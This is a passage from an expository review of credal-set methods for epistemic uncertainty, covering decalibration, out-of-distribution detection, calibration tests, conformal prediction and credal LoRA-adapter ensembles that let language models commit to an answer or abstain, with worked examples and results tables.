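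CIFAR-10 has a further mismatch, because the networks learned from the labels that came with the dataset, while the votes came later from different people. More training data would teach a network how the original labellers behaved, and they may have confused cats with dogs more or less often than the online workers who voted on the tiny images. ChaosNLI avoids this problem because Löhr and colleagues drew its training labels from the votes.

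### Decalibration on photographs, tables and captions

Decalibration, which shifts the logits of a single trained network, did surprisingly well on coverage and efficiency. Hofman and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it beat the relative-likelihood ensemble on both measures where coverage was high, and roughly matched it at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI it did about as well as the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and about as well as credal ensembling at low coverage. Training decalibration's single network took about 36 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for a relative-likelihood ensemble of ten networks and 6 hours for an ordinary ensemble of ten.

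Decalibration can lead on this benchmark's coverage and efficiency measures even though it cannot distinguish a well-tested coin from an untested one, because the test items resemble the training items. For such items, a suitable margin around one good prediction may be enough.

Hofman and colleagues also tried decalibration on models that few outside researchers could afford to retrain. One was TabPFN, a network its developers trained on about 130 million artificial tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts labels for other rows without further training. Because real tables rarely come with true probabilities, the researchers trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on each table, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. TabPFN received only those labels, not the probabilities, and its decalibrated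 sets were small and often contained the forest's probabilities.

The method removes the noise of human votes because the true probabilities are known exactly. The drawback is that these probabilities are a random forest's predictions, and Hofman and colleagues limited the depth of its trees to keep the probabilities from being too extreme. TabPFN may learn the patterns in a forest's predictions more easily than the causes behind a real table.

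The next experiment tested whether the sets could help choose which rows to label next. Starting with an average of two labelled rows per class, the program repeatedly selected the rows with the most epistemic uncertainty for labelling. TabPFN's accuracy generally rose faster this way than with randomly selected rows. Small values of α made the method less effective because nearly every row then had a wide set, so the ranking did little to distinguish between rows. The experiment omitted an obvious comparison with ranking the rows directly by TabPFN's original probabilities.

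For CLIP, which matches images to captions, the decalibrated sets had high coverage and high efficiency on CIFAR-10. CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship in a dry dock, and its set had wide intervals for ship, truck and automobile. For one photograph of a bird, CLIP was confident when the class names were in English and very uncertain when they were in Swahili. Its accuracy on the ten classes in Swahili was 9%, about the same as guessing.

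On skin images, the sets could be dangerously narrow. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical papers, was more accurate than CLIP overall (46% against 25%). But it misclassified a melanoma with high confidence and a narrow set, while CLIP classified it correctly with a wider one. Such errors are to be expected because the method starts from a single network's probabilities, and a modest shift is not enough to correct them when they are confidently wrong.

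### Detecting unfamiliar images

Because true probabilities are scarce, researchers often test uncertainty by training a network on one kind of image, showing it both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, and checking whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

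Löhr and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and used the entropy gap as the uncertainty score. One unfamiliar dataset was SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and another was CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 other classes. The table sets the detection scores beside the coverage of the same kind of ensemble:

| Threshold α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | AUROC with SVHN | AUROC with CIFAR-100 |
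|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.582 | 0.700 |
| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| 0.6 | 0.634 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.948 | 0.916 |

The best setting for flagging unfamiliar images therefore gives sets that contain the human vote shares only half the time. The setting with 75% coverage is barely better than chance at distinguishing house numbers from photographs of animals or vehicles. A user can't get both a trustworthy range and a useful warning about unfamiliar inputs from one value of α.

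This happens because low thresholds widen the sets for every input. At α = 0.2 the ensemble includes a network that misclassifies about half the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and its predictions differ from those of the better networks even on easy photographs. Uncertainty is then almost as high for the familiar images as for the house numbers.

The conflict in the table seems to come from the ensemble's stopping rule, which apparently ignores the amount of data. Credal sets can avoid this conflict. Under the exact likelihood criterion, a coin's interval stays narrow even at a low threshold when data are plentiful. A developer could train one ensemble for each purpose, but this would double the computation, and the set shown to the user would no longer explain the warning.

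The same conflict is more severe for decalibration. Its AUROC with SVHN was 0.894 at α = 1.0, 0.744 at α = 0.8 and 0.303 at α = 0.4, so at the lowest setting it usually rated the familiar image as more uncertain. An example with two possible answers shows how this can happen. If the plausible shifts can double or halve the odds, the entropy gap is 0.09 bits for a prediction of 99% and 0.32 bits for a prediction of 70%, so the less confident prediction looks more uncertain, as it should. If the shifts can multiply or divide the odds by 100, the gaps become 0.999 and 0.960, and the order reverses. Networks tend to be most confident about familiar images, so a large enough shift makes those images look the most uncertain.

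AUROC also doesn't measure how wide the sets are, since it depends only on their order by width. The interval-output network scored 0.943 with SVHN, almost as much as the best relative-likelihood ensemble, although its sets were nearly single points and contained the vote shares for only 9% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its intervals were slightly wider for house numbers, which is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a user who looked at any one of these sets would think the probabilities were almost certain.

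A system can detect unfamiliar inputs without a credal set. Hofman and colleagues compared decalibration with a method that fits a bell curve to each class in the network's feature space and flags inputs that land where the curves are low. The bell-curve method scored 0.973 with SVHN, higher than any credal method in their tests, but did worse than decalibration on photographs of clothing. They point out that it measures how familiar an input is, whereas a credal set describes uncertainty about the probabilities of the answers. They add that it isn't clear how familiarity should affect a decision.

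Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025), whose criticism Löhr and colleagues discuss, object to the whole practice. They argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the label, not whether an input comes from a new source. An input from a new source can still have a clear label. ImageNet, another of the "unfamiliar" datasets, contains many photographs of dogs, and a CIFAR-10 classifier may be justified in labelling them as dogs. A narrow set is right for such a photograph, but it lowers the AUROC. Conversely, a patient with an unusual combination of common symptoms may look familiar even though the data do not determine the diagnosis. For a photograph of a house number, none of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct, and no distribution over them can express that.

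This criticism seems correct, and it weakens the detection results as evidence about underdetermined answers. A high AUROC shows that a system could usefully warn about inputs from a very different source, but not that the set is wide exactly when the data leave the answer open.

### The local method under corruption

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October 2026, Löhr and colleagues tested their newer, local method, which sets the width of each credal set by counting similar training examples. It had the highest AUROC on all six unfamiliar datasets, including 0.980 on SVHN, against 0.972 for the best competing method, and 0.931 on CIFAR-100, against 0.918. These scores used the entropy gap, which is a questionable measure, so they repeated the test with the average interval width, and the local method still came first on every dataset.

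The local method's lead is small compared with the effect of the experimental setup. The relative-likelihood ensemble with α = 0.95 scored 0.917 with SVHN in the 2025 experiments and 0.969 in the 2026 experiments, which used ten members instead of 20 and a somewhat different training procedure. The 2026 comparison also ran that ensemble and decalibration at α = 0.95 on the grounds that this value had worked best before, although both had scored higher at α = 1.0 earlier. Its consistency across six datasets is better evidence for the local method than the size of any one difference.

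To test the method's purpose more directly, the researchers trained a network on microscope images of blood cells, then corrupted the test images in 11 ways at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy fell sharply. The local method's sets grew much wider, while those from rival methods widened only slightly. Tests with 15 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

This is closer to what a user needs, because the sets widen as the network's answers become less reliable, not only when the input comes from an entirely different dataset. It also supports the researchers' complaint that the width of an ensemble's set depends more on the training procedure than on the input. But the corrupted images have no human votes, so the experiment can't show whether the wider sets contained the right probabilities or were much too wide.

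Löhr and colleagues also tested whether the sets lead to better decisions. They combined each set with a cautious rule that picks one distribution to limit the average loss over the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of cases. On corrupted images of tissue samples, the local method matched or beat its rivals on this measure at every severity. The rivals included an ordinary ensemble with the same rule and two methods that train a network to avoid large losses. The local method's average loss was also lower than theirs when the corruption was severe, and only a little higher when it was mild. This is the best evidence here that letting a set's width depend on the input can improve a decision.

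### A car that never crashes

The same researchers built a small driving simulation in which ignorance is easy to control. A car has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and is safe. Reaching the goal adds 40 points, each step subtracts 1, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The direct route therefore averages 20.4 points, while the detour always scores 14.

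The agents plan from a fixed record of past visits. It contains 1,000 crash-free visits to every safe cell but k visits to each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. One agent maximises its expected points using the crash rates in the record. A second agent uses the same rates but tries to do well in the worst tenth of outcomes. A third has the same aim as the second but replaces each rate with a credal set, which contains every crash probability with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15.

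The difference is greatest when the record contains no crashes. The observed crash rate of a hazard cell is then 0, so the second agent sees no danger and drives in, despite its caution. The third agent's interval for the same cell runs from 0 to an upper limit that depends on the number of visits:

upper probability = 1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This gives 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The third agent therefore took the detour and never crashed, for any value of k. The first agent crashed in about 27% of drives. The second crashed mainly while the hazard cells had few visits, and chose the detour once the record showed the danger.

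The simulation clearly shows what a credal set adds to a point estimate, but it is the easiest possible case. Each cell behaves like a coin, the model class is correct, and a program can compute the exact likelihood interval, so none of the difficulties with neural networks arise. The crash rate is zero because every drive takes a route that cannot crash, which loses about six points per drive on average.

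The comparison also lacks a Bayesian agent. With a uniform prior over crash probabilities, such an agent would estimate a one-in-three chance of crashing in a hazard cell after a single safe visit, which is enough to make a cautious driver take the detour. The experiment shows that treating "no crashes yet" as "no danger" is a mistake, but not that an agent needs a credal set to avoid it.

An agent that assumes the worst about anything it has rarely seen also needs at least one option it has seen many times, which here is the detour. After 1,000 safe visits to each of the detour's 25 intermediate cells, the worst-case chance of a crash over those cells is 4.6%. After only 100 visits to each, it would be 38%, and no route would look safe to the agent.

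### Abstaining on the most uncertain cases

For a system that may decline to answer, the most important use of uncertainty is deciding when to abstain, and selective prediction tests this. The program ranks the test items by uncertainty, abstains on the most uncertain share and answers the rest. If the ranking is good, accuracy on the answered items rises as the program abstains more. Averaging this accuracy over all abstention rates gives a single score.

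González-García and colleagues ran this test with credal sets built from ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 64 tabular datasets. They compared their total-variation measures with the entropy measures and with the Hartley measure, which describes how many answers a set leaves open. These are the average scores, in per cent, on the 59 tabular datasets with at most ten classes:

| Uncertainty used to rank the cases | Total-variation measure | Entropy measure |
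|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Total | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Epistemic | 86.8 | 79.5 |

The Hartley measure of epistemic uncertainty scored 87.1, about the same as the total-variation one. But calculating it means considering every combination of answers, so the computation roughly triples with each extra class, and the researchers did not report it for datasets with more than ten classes. The total-variation measure of epistemic uncertainty took 0.004 seconds for a whole test set, compared with about nine seconds for either alternative. On the two image datasets, the total-variation measures were again competitive with the others.

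The entropy gap was clearly the worst guide to when to abstain. Its accuracy curve was lower on average and erratic. When the program abstained a little more, accuracy held steady or rose only 47% of the time, compared with 65% for the total-variation measure of epistemic uncertainty. This weakness matters for the detection results too, since most of them rely on the entropy gap.

The aleatoric scores did best, which was less expected. The main aleatoric score in the total-variation family is one minus the highest upper probability of any answer. It uses the most confident prediction in the ensemble and ignores how much the members disagree. Ranking cases by disagreement, the information a credal set adds, gave lower accuracy. The same order held on the five datasets with more than ten classes, where the total-variation results were 92.9 for aleatoric, 91.0 for total and 89.8 for epistemic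 uncertainty.

This order is reasonable because the test items came from the same source as the training items. Many errors were therefore probably on cases that are hard however much data a program has, which a measure of ignorance is not meant to find. Still, on this evidence, a developer who only wants fewer errors on ordinary inputs has little reason to abstain when the set is wide rather than when the top probability is low. The comparison also lacked a baseline of one ordinary network that abstains when its top probability is low, so it can't show whether the ensemble was worth building.

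González-García and colleagues describe a pathological case in which one badly calibrated member distorts the result. Their measure of total uncertainty uses the answer with the highest lower probability as the reference for certainty, and a single member can change which answer that is. For example, if nine networks give answers A, B and C the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and a tenth gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the lower probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. B becomes the reference, although no network ranks it first, and adding the tenth network raises total uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.8.

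A bad network is harder for a developer to find and remove in a relative-likelihood ensemble than in an ordinary one, because at low thresholds the ensemble includes poorly fitting networks on purpose, and one of them alone can determine whether a system abstains.

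## Checking and correcting the sets with held-out labels

Most deployed systems receive only one outcome per case, not the vote shares that let researchers measure coverage. One outcome can't show that a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is wrong, but many outcomes together can. If a program often puts the chance of rain at 70%, it should rain on about 70% of those days. A program is calibrated if, among cases where it gives the same probabilities, each answer occurs as often as stated. A developer can use labels held out of training to test a program's credal sets this way and to set their size.

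### Looking for a calibrated mixture

If every credal set contains the true distribution for its input, picking that distribution at each input gives a calibrated predictor. Nobody knows which distribution is the true one, but a developer can search for any calibrated predictor that picks one distribution from each set. If there is none, at least one set doesn't contain the true distribution.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a statistical test for ensembles. It tests the hypothesis that some weighted average of the members' predictions, with the same weights for every input, is calibrated. To find how large a calibration error can arise by chance, the test draws random weights, generates artificial labels from the resulting mixture, and measures the mixture's calibration error on those labels. It repeats this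 100 times and sets the limit at the error exceeded in only 5% of the repetitions. It then searches for the weights with the lowest calibration error on the real labels, and rejects the hypothesis if even that error is above the limit.

The test covered six datasets, four of them with two network architectures, which makes ten comparisons. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks failed one comparison when the test checked only the probability of the top answer, and six when it checked each answer's probability. Single networks failed nine of the ten in both versions of the test.

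A program can pass the test with poor accuracy. One network on CIFAR-10 produced its set of predictions by dropout, which switches off random units on each run. It classified only 30% of the photographs correctly, but it passed the top-answer version of the test because its confidence was correspondingly low. For an ensemble of small networks on the same dataset, the best weights cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 1.5, but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

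Requiring the same weights for every input can make a correct set fail a calibration check. The red coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the blue coin with probability 0.8. Suppose one member of an ensemble predicts 0.2 for red and 0.5 for blue, and the other predicts 0.5 for red and 0.8 for blue. The resulting intervals, [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8], contain the true probabilities. But any mixture that uses the same weights for both coins gives predictions 0.3 apart, while the true probabilities are 0.6 apart, so no such mixture is calibrated.

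In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) therefore let the weights depend on the input. They train a small neural network to choose the weights from one batch of held-out labels, using a loss that combines a proper score with a penalty for calibration error. They then test the mixture on a fresh batch. The test draws artificial labels from the mixture 100 times and rejects the hypothesis if the error on the real labels is higher than 95% of the errors on the artificial ones. In simulations, it rejected true hypotheses about as often as its significance level allowed, and occasionally more often. The older test rejected them too rarely, and with ten possible answers it was also worse at detecting sets that did not contain the truth.

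Jürgens and colleagues also tested ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two architectures and two measures of calibration error. Ensembles of separately trained networks passed all four tests on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ensembles of both architectures failed under a squared-error measure but passed under a logarithmic one, perhaps because the networks were trained with a logarithmic loss. Dropout networks failed four of eight tests on CIFAR-10 and six of eight on CIFAR-100. Accuracy again mattered little, since a dropout network with 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 passed while two with 90% failed.

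The verdict can depend on the measure, so a developer should choose the measure before looking at the results. A failure isn't conclusive either, because the program may not have learned the best weights and may have missed a calibrated mixture in the set.

### A set that passes and is always wrong

Calibration is necessary for a set to contain the truth, but not sufficient. The program that ignores colour gives every coin in the box the interval [0.47, 0.53]. Always predicting 0.5 is calibrated, because half of all tosses from the box land heads. The hypothesis is therefore true, even though the interval misses every coin's true probability by at least 0.27. Jürgens and colleagues describe a starker case, in which the input completely determines the label and a constant prediction of one half is still calibrated.

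In practice their program might catch the error with the coins. The proper score rewards moving the mixture toward 0.47 for red coins and 0.53 for blue ones, and neither figure matches the tosses. A developer who suspects that colour matters can more simply count the heads for each colour. Held-out labels can expose an error in any group that someone thinks to examine, if the group has enough cases, but not at a single input when each input has only one label.

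The tests also don't penalise wide sets. A program that always returns the whole simplex satisfies the hypothesis, so a pass means little unless the sets are narrow.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion for programs that give a distribution of predictions for each yes-or-no question, such as the ten predictions of an ensemble. The program is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same distribution of predictions, the share of "yes" labels equals the mean of that distribution. Suppose an ensemble's predictions average 0.5 for every input in two groups, and its members agree on one group and disagree on the other. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated only if half of the labels in each group are "yes", not just half of the labels overall.

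The spread therefore carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. If 70% of the labels were "yes" in the group with disagreement, the ensemble would be biased there and its spread would be a clue to the bias, which the definition rules out. Hoarau calls the result an impossibility theorem because an epistemically calibrated program can't encode bias in its spread.

Hoarau presents this as complementary to the argument by Jiménez and colleagues that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias. In Hoarau's view, bias prevents a full estimate, but users can still trust the individual predictions of an epistemically calibrated program. But bias means different things in the two arguments. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability at one input, while Hoarau compares it with the average over all inputs that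 get the same predictions. An ensemble that predicts 0.47 and 0.53 for every coin in the box is epistemically calibrated and still wrong by about 0.3 for each coin, so the theorem doesn't answer the objection.

The definition also leaves the size of the spread open. Hoarau restates it as a requirement that the members' average squared error equal their variance. But if f is the share of "yes" labels in a group,

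average of (f − prediction)² = (f − mean prediction)² + variance

so the variance cancels and only f = mean prediction remains. If 60% of a group's labels are "yes", an ensemble that predicts 0.59 and 0.61 passes, and so does one that predicts 0.2 and 1. The criterion can't tell a developer whether a credal set is too wide or too narrow.

Hoarau tested the criterion on CIFAR-10 by asking whether each photograph belonged to one given class. Neural network ensembles and dropout networks had errors of about 0.01 or less on Hoarau's measure, compared with about 0.04 for random forests. Part of the forests' error may come from the measurement itself, which groups inputs whose predictions are similar but not identical. Averaging each tree's predictions over a group reduces the differences between trees but leaves the reported variance unchanged.

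### Choosing a size by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses held-out labels to correct sets instead of testing them. The developer picks a score for how badly a prediction missed. The program computes this score for n held-out cases, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and takes as its threshold the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

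where δ is the share of misses that the developer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, it returns everything that would score at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 held-out cases and the developer accepts 10% misses, so k = 18. The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, so the set covers the truth 90% of the time. With only eight held-out cases, k would be 9, which is more than the number of held-out scores, so the program would have to return every possible answer.

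This argument doesn't require a correct model class. A bad model makes the sets larger, but they still reach the stated coverage.

### Credal sets that cover a stated share of cases

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* applies the method to whole distributions. It needs held-out items with known label distributions, such as the votes of 100 people. One of its scores is the total-variation distance between the predicted distribution and the distribution of votes. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the program predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a new item. The credal set then contains every distribution within 0.2 of that prediction, so the first answer's probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the second's from 0.1 to 0.5 and the third's from 0 to 0.3.

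The experiment on ChaosNLI used 500 items to set the threshold and 500 to test it, with ten random splits. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target for all five scores tried.

The method can also correct the interval for the red and blue coins. A developer who knows the true probabilities of some held-out coins will find that a prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.3. The threshold is therefore 0.3, and the interval becomes [0.2, 0.8], which contains the true probability for both colours.

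Without label distributions, the method gives very wide sets. If every coin is fair and the model correctly predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, but the developer sees only one flip of each held-out coin, the prediction is always 0.5 away from the outcome and the interval becomes [0, 1]. In simulations with artificial data, sets calibrated on one label per item usually covered the true distribution, but the thresholds shrank as the number of labels per item grew.

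The guarantee applies to the vote shares, not the true distribution. To extend it, the developer must know how much the noise in the votes can change the score. Suppose the change is below some amount ε for at least 95% of items. For a 90% guarantee on the true distribution, the developer must calibrate for about 5.3% misses instead of 10% and add ε to the threshold. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* leaves open how to choose ε for practical problems.

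Another drawback of a distance score, for a system meant to flag doubt, is that the radius is the same for every input. As with decalibration, the well-tested coin and the untossed coin would get the same interval.

### Shortlists from credal sets

If a credal set contains the true distribution for an input, it can be used to guarantee a minimum probability that a shortlist contains the right answer for that input, not just on average. For example, if the set gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1, the shortlist of A and B contains the right answer with probability at least 0.9. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) build such lists automatically in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*.

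Their program gives each answer a probability of appearing on the list. It sets these probabilities so that the list is as short as possible on average but still contains the right answer at least 90% of the time under every distribution in the set. For the three football predictions at the start, it would always list a win, and it would list a loss 86% of the time and a draw 71% of the time. Randomizing keeps the average length down, but two users with the same case can get different lists.

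This promise fails if the credal set misses the truth. Javanmardi and colleagues built sets from ensembles and counted the inputs for which the list reached 90% according to the human votes. They then corrected the lists by raising the required level until enough held-out items reached 90%:

| Dataset | Inputs reaching 90%, uncorrected | Corrected with votes | Corrected with single labels | Average list length, uncorrected and corrected with votes |
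|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 90% | 52% | 1.09 and 1.45 of 10 |
| ChaosNLI | 61% | 91% | 90% | 2.00 and 2.40 of 3 |
| QualityMRI | 33% | 94% | 77% | 1.36 and 1.93 of 2 |

On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected lists contained the recorded label 90% of the time on average, but coverage reached 90% for only about half of the individual photographs. Correcting with single labels left these lists unchanged because they already contained those labels often enough. Correcting with votes worked on all three datasets, but on QualityMRI the lists almost always contained both possible ratings, so they were of little use to a radiologist.

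The researchers also made lists from conformal credal sets that contained the vote shares for 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and these lists averaged 6.55 of the ten labels. Lowering the coverage to 80% shortened the lists to an average of 1.72 labels, and 93% of the photographs still reached the 90% level. Requiring the credal set itself to contain the truth can therefore be much stricter than necessary for a useful shortlist.

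### Intervals that widen where data are scarce

A conformal method can use a score that already reflects how much evidence there is about an input. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) does this for regression, where the answer is a number. The method samples many models from a Bayesian neural network. For a new input, each model gives an interval that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The method discards the most extreme lower and upper ends and forms an envelope from the rest. An adaptive version discards fewer ends where training examples are scarce, which makes the envelope wider.

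The score is the distance by which the true number falls outside the envelope, counted as negative when it falls inside. The program finds the threshold τ from held-out cases as before and moves both ends of the envelope outward by τ, or inward if τ is negative. The final width has three parts:

width = average width of the models' intervals + extra width of the envelope + 2τ

Suppose the models' price intervals for one house are $40,000 wide on average, the envelope is $60,000 wide and τ is $5,000. The final interval is $70,000 wide, of which $40,000 reflects chance, $20,000 reflects disagreement between models and $10,000 is the correction.

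On 12 datasets, the intervals reached the 90% coverage target on average. Cabezas and colleagues also compared interval widths for unusual and typical inputs. On a dataset about concrete, a standard conformal method made the intervals for unusual inputs 17% narrower than those for typical ones, while the adaptive version of CREDO made them 15% wider. One of the two CREDO versions widened its intervals for unusual inputs the most on eight of the 12 datasets, and another method widened them more on the other four.

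This comes closer to showing a user where the data are thin. But held-out labels can be used to check only the total width, not how it is divided into parts. If all the models share a bias, τ grows for every input, and the part that is supposed to show ignorance stays small where the bias is worst.

### What a 90% guarantee covers

All these guarantees are averages over exchangeable cases. Suppose 90% of a system's inputs are common cases, with 95% coverage, and 10% are rare cases, with 45% coverage. Average coverage is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. If rare cases later make up half of the inputs, coverage falls to 70%, but the program still reports sets built for 90%. Even the per-input guarantee for the corrected shortlists holds only for a stated share of inputs, and nobody can tell which inputs are the exceptions.

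The average is also over the held-out batches the developer might have collected. The finished system's coverage typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points with 19 held-out cases, and by about one point with 1,000. A developer who needs assurance about one particular system therefore needs a large batch. They also need fresh labels after release to notice when the inputs change.

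When a system can abstain, the guarantee may not hold for the questions it answers, because it covers all cases together. Suppose a system's sets miss the truth 10% of the time overall, and it answers the half of its questions with the narrowest sets and abstains on the rest. If all the misses fall in the answered half, the sets there miss the truth 20% of the time. To control errors among the answers, a developer has to calibrate the abstention rule itself, as some language-model systems do.

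## Experiments with language models that commit or abstain

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In that sense it is a classifier with tens of thousands of labels, but its labels are tokens rather than answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so two models can agree on the answer while giving quite different probabilities to the next token. A credal set over tokens would count this difference in wording as ignorance.

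Cost is another obstacle. The relative-likelihood ensemble trains 20 networks from scratch, which is out of the question for a large language model.

### Likelihood after preference training

Relative likelihood also needs a maximum-likelihood model to compare others with, and most released chatbots are not maximum-likelihood fits to any collection of text. After the original training, developers usually train the model further on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. A common training goal is to maximise

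average reward − β · KL(new model‖original model)

where β sets the price of moving away. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer y by exp(reward(y)/β) and rescales.

Suppose 100 training documents answer a question, 60 with "yes" and 40 with "no", and the original model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If raters prefer "yes" and its reward is higher by 2β, the odds of "yes" rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the new model gives it 92%, even though there is no new evidence about the question. The new model's relative likelihood on the 100 documents is below 10⁻¹⁶, so any ordinary threshold would exclude the model that the company deploys. Using the new model as the reference doesn't help, because the original model would then have a relative likelihood far above 1.

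Some methods fit the raters' comparisons by maximum likelihood, but a high likelihood on these comparisons means that a model predicts which answers people prefer, not which are true. A developer can get a usable reference by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on questions with known answers. But the likelihood then reflects only the evidence in those questions and answers, not the much larger body of text from which the model learned most of its facts. Decalibrating CLIP on CIFAR-10 labels had the same limitation.

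### Five adapters on one base model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use LoRA adapters to avoid full retraining. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model and adjusted in training. The researchers train five adapters per base model and dataset, at about one GPU-hour each. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, random seed, random resample of the training data, and which parts of the network they change. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of the five resulting distributions. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer, a condition called interval dominance. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no other answer dominates.

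For multiple-choice questions, the program applies this rule to the first token. For open questions that often fails, as an example with Llama shows. A passage about Diwali ends by mentioning special holiday meals, and the question is what families make for the event. The adapters gave these probabilities:

| | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
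| First token "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| All answers meaning special food | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.776 | 0.797 |

The adapters differ on a capital letter, so no first token dominates and the program can't commit. Instead, it generates whole answers. At each step it keeps up to eight partial answers, dropping any whose highest probability under any adapter is below the best finished answer's lowest. It then uses each of the five adapters to check whether pairs of finished answers mean the same thing, merges the pairs that all five classify as equivalent, and sums each adapter's probabilities for answers with the same meaning.

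The search misses some answers, which in the example account for 13% to 22% of the probability, depending on the adapter. Since the meaning of these answers is unknown, the program adds the missing probability to the upper probability of every meaning. It commits only if the winner's lower probability is also at least as large as the missing share. Here the winner's lower probability is 0.776 and the missing share is 0.224, so the program commits to "special food", which is correct.

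In practice, the rule behaves like a threshold of one half, although Manchingal and colleagues present it as having no threshold. If every adapter gives an answer more than 50%, less than 50% is left for everything else, so no rival's upper probability can reach the answer's lower probability. The rule can commit below one half only when the remaining probability is spread over several rivals, which is rare. When Manchingal and colleagues compared it with a rule that answers whenever the lower probability is at least 0.5, the two differed on nine of 2,250 questions. A cut-off of one half suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the cut-off should be 0.8, and on one dataset that cut-off reduced Llama's answer rate from 40% to 16%.

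### Answer rates and accuracy

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three open models from 2024. On two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the systems answered 73% to 91% of questions and got roughly 90% to 98% of those right. The open questions came from CoQA, which asks about a passage, and TriviaQA, which the researchers used with and without a supporting passage. Each result below is for 250 questions:

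| Dataset | Base model | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy if it always answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Gemma | 47.6% | 96% | 78% |
| CoQA | Llama | 40.4% | 95% | 75% |
| CoQA | Qwen | 30.8% | 91% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Gemma | 45.6% | 96% | 76% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama | 32.0% | 96% | 77% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Qwen | 24.4% | 95% | 56% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Gemma | 1.2% | 100% | 83% |
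| TriviaQA, with passage | Llama | 1.2% | 100% | 86% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Qwen | 6.4% | 94% | 76% |

On CoQA and on TriviaQA without a passage, the model answered at most half of the questions under the rule, and more than 90% of its answers were correct. When the researchers replaced or altered the CoQA passages so that they no longer supported the answers, the model answered only 4% to 8% of the questions, and about two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong.

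The results for TriviaQA with a passage are much less encouraging. The system answered only three of 250 questions (1.2%), although its best guess was right more than 80% of the time. It answered far more often without the passage, whereas if the width of the set reflected ignorance, having the passage should have led it to answer more. Formatting partly explains this. One adapter had learned to copy the lower-case style of the reference answers while the others used capitals, and the search missed about 80% of the probability.

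To compare the credal score with rivals, the researchers had each method rank the questions and answer the 80% it was most confident about. The rivals included the entropy of the base model's first token, the same entropy after averaging the five adapters, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's sampled answers varies. These are the accuracies, averaged over the three base models:

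| Dataset | Base model's entropy | Semantic entropy | Average of the five adapters | Credal lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 77.0% | 76.3% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 68.8% | 72.7% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 78.0% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

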